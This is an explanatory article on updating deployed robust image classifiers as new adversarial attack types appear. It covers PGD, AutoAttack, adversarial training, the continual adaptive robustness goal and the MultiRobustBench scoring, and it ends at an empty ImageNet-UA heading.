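# Updating Deployed Robust Image Classifiers When New Attack Types Appear

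## Attack types and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Anyone who can tamper with the picture beforehand has a good chance of changing the label. A small, deliberate alteration can change the answer from "dog" to "frog" while a person still sees a dog. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They can train networks to resist a given kind of alteration fairly well, but most of these defences cover only one kind, and people keep inventing others.

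Suppose a company deploys a classifier trained to resist small changes in pixel values, as measured by l2 distance, and a research group later publishes a paper on attacks that shift pixels slightly in space. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) starts from this case. It reports results for an l2-trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 91% of unaltered test images correctly, about 70% under l2 attack and about 2% under spatial shifts, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing. The company now has to repair the model quickly without losing its l2 resistance, an aim that Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, named continual adaptive robustness.

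An attack type is unforeseen for a model if it played no part in training that model. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the real-world example of online advertisers who perturb the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

### The allowed changes and the search among them

An attack type, or threat model, is a set of allowed changes. For each image x it fixes a set T(x) of altered images that the attacker may submit in its place. Dai and colleagues give the l2 case as an example:

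$$T(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_2 \le 0.5\}$$

Here l2 is the attack type and 0.5 is its strength, usually written epsilon. Researchers pick epsilon small enough that the correct label should stay the same for every image in the set, since otherwise a classifier might be marked wrong for a correct answer.

The ideal attack would return the image in the set T(x) with the highest loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. Nobody can compute this in general. For the common distance bounds, the exact problem is NP-hard even with a single-layer network, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*. Attackers and testers therefore use a search procedure that may miss the worst image. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound because the search can fail even when T(x) contains an image that the classifier gets wrong.

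The usual procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It assumes a white-box attacker, one who has the network's weights. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{T(x)}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The search begins at a random point near the original image. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss L, given the weights θ and the correct label y. The procedure moves every value by α in that direction. If the result is outside the allowed set, the projection Π replaces it with the nearest allowed image, and the next step starts from there. For CIFAR-10 training, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 and limited the total change in each pixel value to 8, on a scale from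 0 to 255.

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attribute these failures to the fixed step size and the standard cross-entropy loss. The problem with the loss is easy to reproduce by multiplying all of a classifier's logits, the scores it converts into class probabilities, by a large constant. This changes no decision, but it pushes the top probability so close to one that the computed gradient becomes zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. On one published defence the gradient was zero almost everywhere, and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to get a lower and much more accurate estimate of robustness.

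Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model without using gradients. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier ones. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and got a lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They propose AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

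A deployed model can turn out weaker than its owner thought in two ways. A better search within a known attack type corrects an estimate of the model's robustness that was wrong from the start. The old estimate may also have been sound until a new attack type enlarged the set of images the model has to handle. The company in the example has the second problem.

### What the main types allow

The oldest attack types limit the numerical size of the change to the image. Pixel values here range from 0 to 1, with three per pixel for red, green and blue.

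- **l-infinity** limits the largest change to any single value. The usual CIFAR-10 limit is 8/255, so every value may move by about 3% of its range.
- **l2** limits ordinary Euclidean distance: square all the changes, add them, take the root. The usual limit is 0.5.
- **l1** limits the sum of the absolute changes. Several published defences train with a limit of 2000/255, or about 7.8.

These sets overlap, but none of the three contains another. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255, which the l-infinity limit allows, gives an l2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the l2 limit. An l2 attacker can change a single value by half its range, sixteen times what the l-infinity limit allows. An l1 attacker can change seven values from their minimum to their maximum.

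All three distances are poor measures of how different two images look to a person. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same, yet its l2 distance from the original is large. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) builds the StAdv attack on this observation. Each pixel of the new image takes its value from a slightly displaced point in the original, blended from the four nearest pixels, and the attack searches for displacements that fool the classifier. Instead of limiting changes in pixel values, it penalises differences in how neighbouring pixels move, so the picture bends smoothly. When 93 online participants had to pick the more realistic of an original and its StAdv version, they chose the altered one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

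Elastic attacks also warp the image. In the version by Kang and colleagues, the attacker chooses a displacement for each pixel within a hard limit, then smooths the displacements with a blur before applying them to the image. Their JPEG attack converts small patches of the image into frequency coefficients, as JPEG files do, runs PGD on those coefficients and converts the result back to pixels.

ReColor, from *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), applies a single function to the colour of every pixel, so that all pixels of the same red become the same slightly different red. This preserves edges and shading, so each colour can change more before anyone notices. The attack can change red-green-blue values by about 25/255, three times the usual l-infinity limit. A stronger version works in CIELUV, a colour space in which distances roughly match perceived differences, with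 a limit of 0.06 per coordinate.

The broadest attack type is meant to include every change a person would not notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, limit the attacker by LPIPS, a distance computed with another neural network. LPIPS passes the original and altered images through that network, rescales the activations at each layer, and takes the Euclidean distance between the two resulting lists of numbers. In their study with human raters, LPIPS tracked how visible the changes were across seven kinds of attack. Searching within this limit is awkward because a network defines the boundary, so they offer two procedures. PPGD imitates PGD with approximate steps and projections. LPA replaces the hard limit with a penalty, which it subtracts from the attack's objective when the distance exceeds the limit.

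*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) combines nine attack types in one benchmark: the three distance bounds, StAdv, ReColor, elastic, two JPEG variants and LPIPS. The two that move pixels, elastic and StAdv, were generally the hardest to defend against.

### Training on the worst image found

Adversarial training replaces ordinary training images with attacked ones. Mądry and colleagues write the objective as

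$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where S is the set of allowed changes δ. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, finding the worst change for the current weights. The outer minimum is the defender's, finding weights for which even the worst change does little harm on average.

In each training step, the program draws a batch of labelled images, which might include a photograph of a ship. It adds a little random noise to the photograph and runs seven PGD steps against the current network, producing an altered image that the network may well label "airplane". It then holds that image fixed, computes the loss against the correct label "ship", and adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. Because the weights have changed, the program has to search again from scratch for the next batch. Each training step needs seven gradient computations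 for the search and one for the weights, so it takes roughly eight times as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

Adversarial training updates the weights as if the altered image were fixed, but the worst image changes whenever the weights do, so the update might not reduce the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem shows that it does for smooth functions, because the gradient at the worst image gives a descent direction for the full min-max objective. Neural networks are not smooth enough for the theorem, and PGD finds only an approximate worst image, so the evidence that the method works for them is experimental. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. Their larger CIFAR-10 network reached 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack and 87.3% on unaltered images, where the same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2%.

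The objective also shows why the protection depends on the attack used in training. The loss includes only images in the set S. If S is an l2 ball, a shifted image lies far outside it, so training does not reward the network for classifying it correctly. Some resistance carries over when two attack types alter images in related ways. Laidlaw and Feizi found some transfer between l-infinity changes and recolouring, which both change pixels in place, but a network trained on StAdv scored only 0.5% under l-infinity attack.

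Resisting one type of attack can even make a classifier worse at resisting another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this in a toy problem with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the class, and many weak features, each leaning very slightly towards it. An l-infinity attacker can push every weak feature past zero but can barely change the strong one, so the safe rule is to rely on the strong feature. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but that budget is far too small to shift the sum of the weak features much, so the safe rule is to rely on the weak features. No classifier does better than a coin toss on average over the two attacks. Nearly the same result holds when small rotations and shifts replace the l1 attack. Real photographs are much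 more complex, and the theorem does not show that the conflict is unavoidable for them. On CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, however, networks trained on several attack types at once usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained on each type alone. Combining two specialised networks is not safe either, because the combination may resist neither attack.

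### Four kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack at a stated strength. There are two ways to combine results from several attacks, and they can give very different values.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 images. It labels 70 correctly under attack A and 60 under attack B, and 45 images are in both groups. The average accuracy is (70 + 60) / 2 = 65%. The union accuracy is 45%, because an image counts only if the model labels it correctly under every attack in the set. (The name refers to the union of the two sets of allowed changes; the correctly labeled images are an intersection.) The average does not determine the union accuracy, since groups of 70 and 60 images could overlap by anywhere from 30 to 60.

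Average accuracy is the relevant measure when an attacker chooses an attack type without looking at the image, whereas union accuracy applies when the attacker tries every type on each image and uses any that works. Tramèr and Boneh consider union accuracy the more natural measure for security. For the l2-trained network in the opening example, Dai and colleagues report an average accuracy of 36% over l2, l-infinity, StAdv and ReColor attacks, and a union accuracy of 1.24%.

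Even union accuracy only measures robustness to attack types used one at a time. Laidlaw and Feizi combined recolouring, spatial shifts and l-infinity changes on the same image and tested them against a network trained with TRADES, a well-regarded variant of adversarial training. The network's accuracy was 26.6% under spatial shifts, the most damaging of the three alone, and 5.7% under all three together.

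## Setting the goal for a model that will be updated

Researchers usually define robustness as a one-round game. The defender knows which set of altered images the attacker may use, picks a training method and deploys the resulting model. The attacker then alters the test images. The defender wins if the model's error rate stays within one limit on altered images and another on unaltered ones. In *Position*, Dai and colleagues object that this definition treats the model as fixed and offers no guidance to a defender who loses, who can only start a new game with a different defence. The company whose l2-trained classifier collapses under spatial shifts could instead study the new attack and change the model it has already deployed.

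They want every defence to include a procedure for updating the model quickly, partly because fixed models have a poor record. On MultiRobustBench, the best defence reached only 3.3% accuracy against its worst attack. New attack types are still appearing, and they think it unlikely that any single model will resist them all. They call the missing property resilience, a term from systems engineering. The *Resilience (glossary)* entry in SEBoK, a reference work for that field, includes a US Department of Homeland Security definition under which a resilient system can "rapidly recover from disruption".

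Computer security defenders have long updated their systems after attacks. *Wild Patterns* (2017) gives the example of spam sent as images. Spammers added random noise to the images to evade filters, and defenders responded with classifiers that used low-level visual features. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) gives the standard objection that a purely reactive defender never anticipates the next vulnerability.

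*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) describes when reacting to attacks is good enough. In its model, a defender divides a fixed budget among the steps an attacker could take through a computer network, and after each attack moves some of it to the steps the attacker used. Given enough rounds, the attacker's return on investment is at most slightly higher than it would be against the best fixed defence, even one planned with complete knowledge of the system. The result requires that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can move resources without penalty. An image classifier may not meet either condition. A social media filter can miss some harmful posts for two days without disaster, but one successful impersonation may be disastrous for a face-recognition lock. Moving resources may also carry a penalty, because training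 on a new attack can reduce robustness to old ones. Dai and colleagues' goal goes beyond reaction by also requiring some resistance to attacks the defender hasn't discovered yet.

### Knowledge sets and tolerances

The formal goal, continual adaptive robustness (CAR), starts from two lists of attack types. K_attacker(t) contains the types the attacker knows at time t, and K_defender(t) contains those the defender knows. Neither side forgets an attack, so the lists only grow. A newly published attack enters both lists at once. An attack that the attacker discovers privately enters only the attacker's list, and one that the company's security team finds first enters only the defender's.

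Let L(M, K) be the loss of model M over the attack types in K. It is simplest to read it as an error rate. The defender chooses four numbers: a clean-error limit δ_clean, a tolerance δ_known for familiar attacks, a tolerance δ_unknown that is at least as large, and a grace period Δt. The clean error must stay within δ_clean at all times. The rule for attacked images depends on who knows what:

- If the attacker knows a type that the defender doesn't, the loss over the attacker's list must be at most δ_unknown.
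- If the defender learned of a new type less than Δt ago, the loss over the defender's list must be at most δ_unknown.
- Otherwise, the loss over the defender's list must be at most δ_known.

Dai and colleagues returned to the goal in 2025 to build a training method for it, and they simplified the definition. The new definition has only the defender's list, fixes L as the union loss, and has no separate limit on clean error.

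### A two-day grace period, day by day

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the company allows 15% clean error, sets δ_known at 45% and δ_unknown at 70%, and gives itself two days to recover. A paper on spatial attacks appears at the start of day 10, so both sides learn of the attack at the same time. The company tests its model at noon every day.

| Day | Known attacks | Model | Clean error | Union error | Tolerance | Result |
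|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | l2 | original | 9% | 30% | 45% | pass |
| 10 | l2, spatial | original | 9% | 68% | 70% | pass |
| 11 | l2, spatial | original | 9% | 68% | 70% | pass |
| 12 | l2, spatial | first update | 13% | 48% | 45% | fail |
| 13 | l2, spatial | second update | 16% | 44% | 45% | fail |
| 14 | l2, spatial | third update | 14% | 44% | 45% | pass |

The model doesn't change on day 10, but its measured error jumps because the test now includes a second attack. The looser tolerance applies on days 10 and 11. The first update, on day 12, is much better than the original model but still fails because the stricter tolerance applies again. The second update brings the robust error within tolerance but exceeds the clean-error limit, so it fails under the 2024 definition and passes under the 2025 one. Both definitions require their conditions to hold at all times, so the defence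 as a whole fails even though the company has a satisfactory model by day 14.

The real l2-trained network has an accuracy of about 2% under spatial shifts, so it would already fail on day 10. No update procedure can prevent this, because δ_unknown applies before the update is ready. The first model therefore needs some resistance to attacks it was not trained on.

### When the defender sees only attacked images

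CAR assumes that the defender learns how the new attack works. If the company knows the formulation of a spatial attack, it can run the attack on its own labelled training images and produce as many examples as it needs. Dai and colleagues present this as a simplified version of a harder goal, adversarial resilience, in which the defender has the original training data, the attack types known at the start, and any altered images that attackers have submitted. Those images come without correct labels or clean originals, and an attacker may plant some of them to corrupt the update. In *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a related setting in which defenders get only a few adversarial examples at each stage.

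Resilience is also stricter about old attacks. When a new attack appears, the model must still meet δ_known on all the earlier types, and only the new one gets the looser tolerance. CAR applies the looser tolerance to every attack on the list during the grace period, so an updated model that gained robustness to the spatial attack by giving up half of its l2 robustness could pass on day 11.

The two goals also start counting time at different points. Suppose an attacker had found the spatial attack on day 4 and used it secretly until the company discovered it on day 10. Resilience counts the two days from day 4, so the original model, with its 68% error, fails from day 6. The 2024 version of CAR starts the grace period at discovery, so the original model meets the goal until the end of day 11, by which time attackers have had eight days to use the attack. In the 2025 version, an undiscovered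 attack doesn't count, even if it fools the model every time. Neither version of CAR sets a deadline for discovering an attack, so a defender with poor monitoring can meet the goal while attackers exploit the model for months.

### Average, union and composed loss

The 2024 definition leaves the choice of L open and lists three candidates. Two of them, average and union loss, are simply one minus the average and union accuracy. In symbols, union loss is

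$$L_{\text{union}}(M,K) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{T \in K} \ell\big(M(P_T(x)),\, y\big)$$

Here P_T(x) is the worst image that attack type T allows for x, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. Composed loss lets the attacker apply several types to the same image, one after another, and takes the worst sequence:

$$L_{\text{comp}}(M,K) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{i_1,\dots,i_k} \ell\big(M(P_{i_1}(\cdots P_{i_k}(x))),\, y\big)$$

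where k is the number of types in K.

Average loss across attacks is a poor choice for security because it can hide one very successful attack. It can even fall when the defender learns of a new attack, although the model is no safer. For example, a model with 30% error under one attack and 60% under another averages 45%, and adding a weak attack with 15% error lowers the average to 35%.

Union loss removes both problems, but an attacker who combines types can still cause more errors than it counts. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that split the allowed change between two types, for example using 40% of the l-infinity limit and 60% of the rotation and shift limit. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both of these types had 65.7% union accuracy but 56.0% accuracy under the mixture. Mixing l-infinity with l1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits their proof that, for linear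 classifiers, mixing distance-bounded attacks like these is no stronger than the union, while mixing l-infinity and spatial changes can be stronger.

Composed attacks are stronger still, because each type can use its full budget. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) added attack types one at a time against a network trained on l-infinity attacks. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 38.1% under hue changes alone, 9.0% when the attack also changed saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast, and 2.8% when it added l-infinity changes as well. The order of the steps also matters. With all six types on CIFAR-10, a similar network scored 10.8% when the order was random and 3.7% when the attack searched for a damaging order. A network trained on composed attacks scored 21.8% under the searched order,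 but its accuracy on clean images was 82.1%, compared with 87.0% for the l-infinity network.

Dai and colleagues consider union and composed loss more realistic for security, since an attacker will keep exploiting any weakness and can often combine changes to an image. Union loss is the sensible minimum. Composed loss is closer to what a determined attacker can do, but it needs an extra check, because limits that keep the correct label clear when one attack type is used may not keep it clear when six are combined at full strength.

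### What the definition leaves open

Union loss is awkward as a long-term goal. If nobody updates the model, each newly discovered attack adds another option to the maximum, so the loss can only stay level or rise. For example, the l2-trained CIFAR-10 network loses nearly all its union accuracy once StAdv, l-infinity and ReColor are added to l2.

Updating can reduce the union loss, but only to the lowest value the architecture allows. Adding an attack to the list can't reduce any model's union loss, so it can't reduce that minimum either. With the same architecture, a δ_known that was realistic with one known attack may therefore be impossible with ten, though a larger network might do better. In Tramèr and Boneh's toy problem, no update can meet a tolerance below 50% once the second attack is on the list.

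It is less clear whether real photographs impose such a hard limit. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) took a CIFAR-10 network trained on l-infinity attacks and fine-tuned it on one attack type after another, for three epochs (passes through the training data) each. They measured how each round changed accuracy under the other attacks, and the losses outweighed the gains overall. Training on distance-bounded attacks helped against most of the others, such as blur, fog and snow, but training on most of those tended to reduce robustness to distance-bounded attacks. This is good evidence that learning attacks one at a time reduces robustness overall, but it doesn't rule out a network that resists them all, since training on several types together might preserve more robustness.

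The definition also leaves all the tolerances to the user, and careless choices make it meaningless. On CIFAR-10, a program that answers "dog" for every image has 90% error under every attack, so it will always satisfy a δ_known of 90% or more. The clean-error limit is meant to exclude such models. The 2025 version drops that limit, but δ_known still limits clean error, because the unaltered image is normally among the images an attacker may submit, so clean error can't exceed union error. This limit is loose enough that, with δ_known at 45%, a model that mislabels 40% of ordinary photographs could still pass.

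Frequent discoveries can also keep δ_known from ever applying, because the looser tolerance applies whenever any attack on the list is newer than the grace period. If a new type appeared every day and the grace period were two days, even attacks the company had known about for years would never be held to δ_known. A defender who expects frequent discoveries should hold older attacks to δ_known separately, as the definition of resilience does.

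### Two older problems as special cases

Before CAR, researchers mostly studied defence against several attacks in two forms, and both fit the new definition if the lists stop changing. In simultaneous multiattack robustness, the defender knows several types from the start and the attacker knows exactly the same ones. There is never a new attack, so δ_known applies throughout. In unforeseen attack robustness, the attacker can produce images that none of the defender's known types allow, and the defender never learns how. Then δ_unknown applies throughout. (With a single type on both lists, CAR reduces to the ordinary one-round game.)

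On days 10 and 11, the company faces the unforeseen problem and relies on whatever resistance its original model has to spatial shifts. From day 12, it faces the multiattack problem and must resist l2 and spatial attacks together.

Each older problem also suggests a simple way to pursue CAR. The company could retrain from scratch on all known attacks whenever the list grows, but this is slow and would require a long grace period. It could also train one model for general resistance to unforeseen attacks and never update it. This requires no recovery time, but existing defences of this kind are weak enough across many attacks that δ_known would have to be very high. In 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed continual robust training, which fine-tunes the deployed model to try to avoid both drawbacks.

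## Testing a model against many attacks at once

To check whether its model is within δ_known or δ_unknown, the company has to run every attack on its list. It also needs some idea of how the model will perform against attacks nobody has published yet. Researchers used to choose their own tests for defences against several attacks, typically using a few attack types at one strength each, so their results were hard to compare. In 2023, Dai and colleagues built MultiRobustBench to run the same tests on all such defences.

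### The attacks and the models

MultiRobustBench runs nine attack types on CIFAR-10 at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks. The strengths go well past the usual limits, which is useful because attackers may exceed the strength a defender trained against. The l2 attacks increase in steps of 0.125 up to 2.5, five times the usual 0.5, and the l-infinity attacks reach 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255.

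For each attack type, the program uses a binary search to find the lowest strength that fools the model on a given image, because running 180 separate searches on every image would be slow. The model's accuracy at any strength is the share of images that take a stronger attack to fool. For the three distance-bounded types, Dai and colleagues also cut AutoAttack from four searches to two.

They accept only models that meet three conditions borrowed from RobustBench, a leaderboard for l2 and l-infinity robustness. The model must always give the same output for the same image, its gradients must not be zero, and it must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues explain that designs that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. They acknowledge that randomness can sometimes help a defence, but they prefer reliable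 measurements to a leaderboard open to everyone.

The leaderboard had sixteen models at publication. Six used adversarial training on l2 or l-infinity attacks alone, and five trained on l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together. Three used variation regularization, which penalizes differences between the logits of two attacked versions of an image. One used perceptual adversarial training, which trains on LPIPS attacks, and the last trained on random changes, without adversarial examples. No model had trained on all the attack types in the test, so the benchmark mostly measures resistance to unforeseen attacks.

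### Scoring a model against specialists

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so raw accuracy can mislead. If even the best possible model gets 20% under a strong elastic attack, 18% is a good result. Under a weak l2 attack it would be terrible. Dai and colleagues therefore divide the model's accuracy by the best accuracy attainable against the same attack. They call the result the competitiveness ratio, or CR. For a model h and a set of attacks K, the average and worst-case versions are

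$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}(h;K) = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_{P \in K}\left[\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}\right]$$

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}(h;K) = 100 \times \min_{P \in K}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

Here P is one attack type at one strength, acc(h, P) is the accuracy of model h under P, and acc*(P) is the best attainable accuracy under P. On the leaderboard, K contains the 180 attacks and the no-attack case, all weighted equally.

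Nobody knows the true acc*(P), so Dai and colleagues estimate it by adversarially training a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, only on attack P. They train three such networks per attack and average their accuracies. If each attack strength has its own three networks, the total is 540, plus three networks with ordinary training for the case of no attack.

If the specialist reaches 60% accuracy under an attack and a model reaches 45%, the model scores 45/60 × 100 = 75. The following invented results extend the example to four attacks.

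| Attack | Model's accuracy | Specialist's accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 45% | 60% | 75 |
| ReColor | 56% | 70% | 80 |
| StAdv | 6% | 50% | 12 |
| Elastic | 5% | 20% | 25 |

The average score is 48 and the worst-case score is 12. The model's accuracy is lowest under the elastic attack, but StAdv sets the worst-case score because a specialist does much better than the model against it. This helps a defender distinguish a weakness that training could probably fix from an attack that is hard for every model.

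The worst-case score is based on the single attack that does the most damage, relative to the specialist, across the whole test set. Union accuracy is stricter in this respect because it uses the worst attack for each image. In the table, union accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 5%.

Dai and colleagues also tried combining the same accuracies differently, dividing the model's lowest accuracy by the specialists' lowest accuracy, which can come from a different attack. The same three models still led the worst-case ranking, but their order reversed, so small differences near the top of that ranking mean little.

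### The stability constant

A second score measures how suddenly a model fails when it meets an attack that is no harder than the ones it trained on. Dai and colleagues define the difficulty s(P) of an attack as the specialist's error rate. The stability constant, or SC, is the steepest change in accuracy between an attack the defender trained on and any other attack of similar difficulty:

$$\mathrm{SC}(h) = \max_{\substack{P_1 \in K_{\text{learner}},\; P_2 \in K \\ 0 < |s(P_1)-s(P_2)| \le \alpha}} \frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}$$

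K_learner is the set of attacks used in training, and α is 3 percentage points. Suppose a model scores 70% under an l2 attack with a specialist error of 30%, and 50% under a recolouring attack with a specialist error of 32%. The slope between these two attacks is 20/2 = 10. If the model scores 5% under a spatial attack with a specialist error of 30.1%, the slope between that attack and the l2 attack is 65/0.1 = 650, so the SC is at least 650. A lower SC is better.

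The published values reach into the thousands, with a high of 5,823 for perceptual adversarial training. Accuracy can't change by more than 100 points, so a value that high requires two attacks whose specialist errors differ by less than 0.02 points, which is equivalent to two images in a test set of 10,000. Retraining the specialists would probably change their errors by more than that. The score identifies models that fail abruptly on unfamiliar attacks, but its exact value depends heavily on chance.

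The SC also depends on what the model trained on. The model trained without adversarial examples has the lowest SC on the leaderboard, 1.75, because it trained only on unaltered images, and few attacks are about as easy to classify as those. The MultiRobustBench site advises comparing SC only between models trained on the same attacks. Variation regularization gave a lower SC than plain adversarial training in the l2, l-infinity and LPIPS groups. The lowest SC in the l2 group was 458, from a larger network trained with a million extra synthetic images.

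### What the models scored

The best average score was 67.76 and the best worst-case score was 3.30. These are the top three models on each ranking:

| Ranking | Attacks used in training | Clean accuracy | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | l1, l2 and l-infinity, with extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Average | l2, with extra synthetic data | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Average | l1, l2 and l-infinity | 81.45% | 63.54 |
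| Worst case | LPIPS, with variation regularization | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| Worst case | LPIPS | 71.58% | 3.04 |
| Worst case | none (random changes only) | 72.14% | 2.47 |

No model ranks in the top three for both average and worst-case scores. The model with the second-best average, trained only on l2 attacks, therefore scored no more than 2.47 in the worst case. A company that looked only at the average would conclude that l2 training had prepared its model quite well for new attacks.

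The mix of attacks helps explain the high averages. Five of the nine types limit changes to pixel values or JPEG coefficients, and only StAdv and elastic attacks are designed to move pixels. A model trained on distance-bounded attacks therefore has a fair chance against most of the nine, and even complete failure on one spatial type affects only a ninth of the average. The average also includes many weak attacks that a decently trained model can withstand.

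Dai and colleagues also computed the average ratio separately for each attack type. The best scores on the two hardest types were only 38.48 for elastic attacks and 50.35 for StAdv. Two different models achieved these scores, and neither was in the top three on average. The model with the best StAdv score had trained on LPIPS attacks, and the one with the best elastic score had trained on l-infinity attacks with extra data.

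The three models with the best worst-case scores also had the lowest clean accuracies of the 16. Dai and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off between the two. The evidence is weak, since all the worst-case scores are close to zero and the models differ in architecture, training data and method.

### Why "worse than random guessing" is correct

MultiRobustBench states that, in the worst case, "all existing models perform worse than random guessing." Random guessing is about 10% accurate on CIFAR-10, and no attack can lower that accuracy because the guesses don't depend on the image.

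The 2024 position paper on continual adaptive robustness gives the best worst-case result as 3.3% accuracy, but 3.30 is a ratio, the model's accuracy as a percentage of the specialist's accuracy on the same attack. If the specialist reached 60%, the model reached about 2%. Since no specialist can exceed 100%, the model's accuracy was at most 3.3%, and almost certainly lower. Random guessing, at 10% accuracy, would have a ratio of at least 10 on every attack, so its worst-case score would be at least three times that of the best defence.

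A trained network can do worse than chance because its output depends on the image, which lets an attacker alter each image to push it towards a wrong label. Dai and colleagues saw this during l-infinity training. An untrained network is essentially guessing and keeps about 10% accuracy under any attack. Over the first 50 epochs, the network's worst-case score fell quickly as it learned to recognise objects and became easier to mislead.

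Random guessing is still not a better classifier, since it mislabels nine in ten ordinary photographs. The comparison also depends on the number of classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, random guessing is right 0.1% of the time, so a model with 1% accuracy under attack would score higher than guessing and still be practically defenceless.

### Network size, training length and extra data

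The leaderboard models differ in too many ways to show what makes one better than another, so Dai and colleagues trained their own networks, changing one factor at a time. They repeated each experiment with four kinds of training: on LPIPS; on l-infinity; on l2; and on l1, l2 and l-infinity together. To save time, they tested these networks with weaker searches than the leaderboard uses, which can inflate scores.

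**Network size.** Dai and colleagues compared ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers. The two smaller networks generally had higher CR than the two larger ones, whichever attacks were used in training. This was surprising because larger networks usually do better against the attack used in training. Dai and colleagues think the larger networks overfit to the attack types they have seen. With l-infinity training, the 101-layer network had much higher clean accuracy than the small ones but lower CR. With LPIPS training, the small networks were better on both measures, although on StAdv and ReColor the larger networks tended to have higher worst-case scores.

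**Training length.** Over 200 epochs, longer training generally raised the average score and lowered the worst-case score. With LPIPS training, the worst-case score fell because of elastic attacks, while scores on most other attack types kept improving. Dai and colleagues then added elastic attacks to the training, at only one strength, and the score curves hardly changed. This suggests that adding an attack to training doesn't always fix the weakness it exposed.

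Adding a million synthetic images to the training set raised the average score in every experiment. The worst-case score stayed about the same with LPIPS and l-infinity training, fell with l2 training, and rose with training on all three distance-bounded types. Extra data helped the LPIPS-trained network against most attacks but substantially reduced its worst-case scores on StAdv and ReColor. That network's average score of 69.14 is higher than the leaderboard's best, but the two aren't comparable because Dai and colleagues tested the network with the weaker searches.

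The experiments suggest that the usual ways of improving robustness to a known attack mainly help against similar attacks. A bigger network or more data may therefore not prepare a company for spatial attacks.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The specialists' accuracy is a convenient baseline, but it isn't the best attainable accuracy. A larger network could beat a ResNet-18 specialist and score above 100. If adversarial training works poorly for some attack, the specialist will be weak and other models will score higher than they should. Each specialist also has to resist only one attack, and a single model may be unable to match all of them at once, so the highest possible average score is unknown.

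CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and results on them may not carry over to ordinary photographs. The main reason for using them is that they require less computation. The original leaderboard took 2,880 evaluations, and Dai and colleagues say the tests require a great deal of computation for large networks or for datasets such as ImageNet.

The attack list is fixed, too, and leaves out stickers, patches and combinations of attacks, for example. The MultiRobustBench site shows results for a few more types, including fog, snow and changes of hue, but these don't affect the rankings. In December 2025 the site still described the same nine attack types and 20 strengths, and only the CIFAR-10 dataset, though it invited contributors to add new attacks and defences.

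For the company, the benchmark's most serious limitation is that it tests only a finished model. It doesn't measure how long an update takes, how much robustness to earlier attacks is lost, or whether the result depends on the order in which the attacks were discovered. Defenders can run the tests before and after each update, but their results can't be compared if they choose different sequences of attacks. There seems to be no standard benchmark for updating a model, with an agreed starting model, agreed sequences of attacks and a limit on training time.

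### ImageNet-UA

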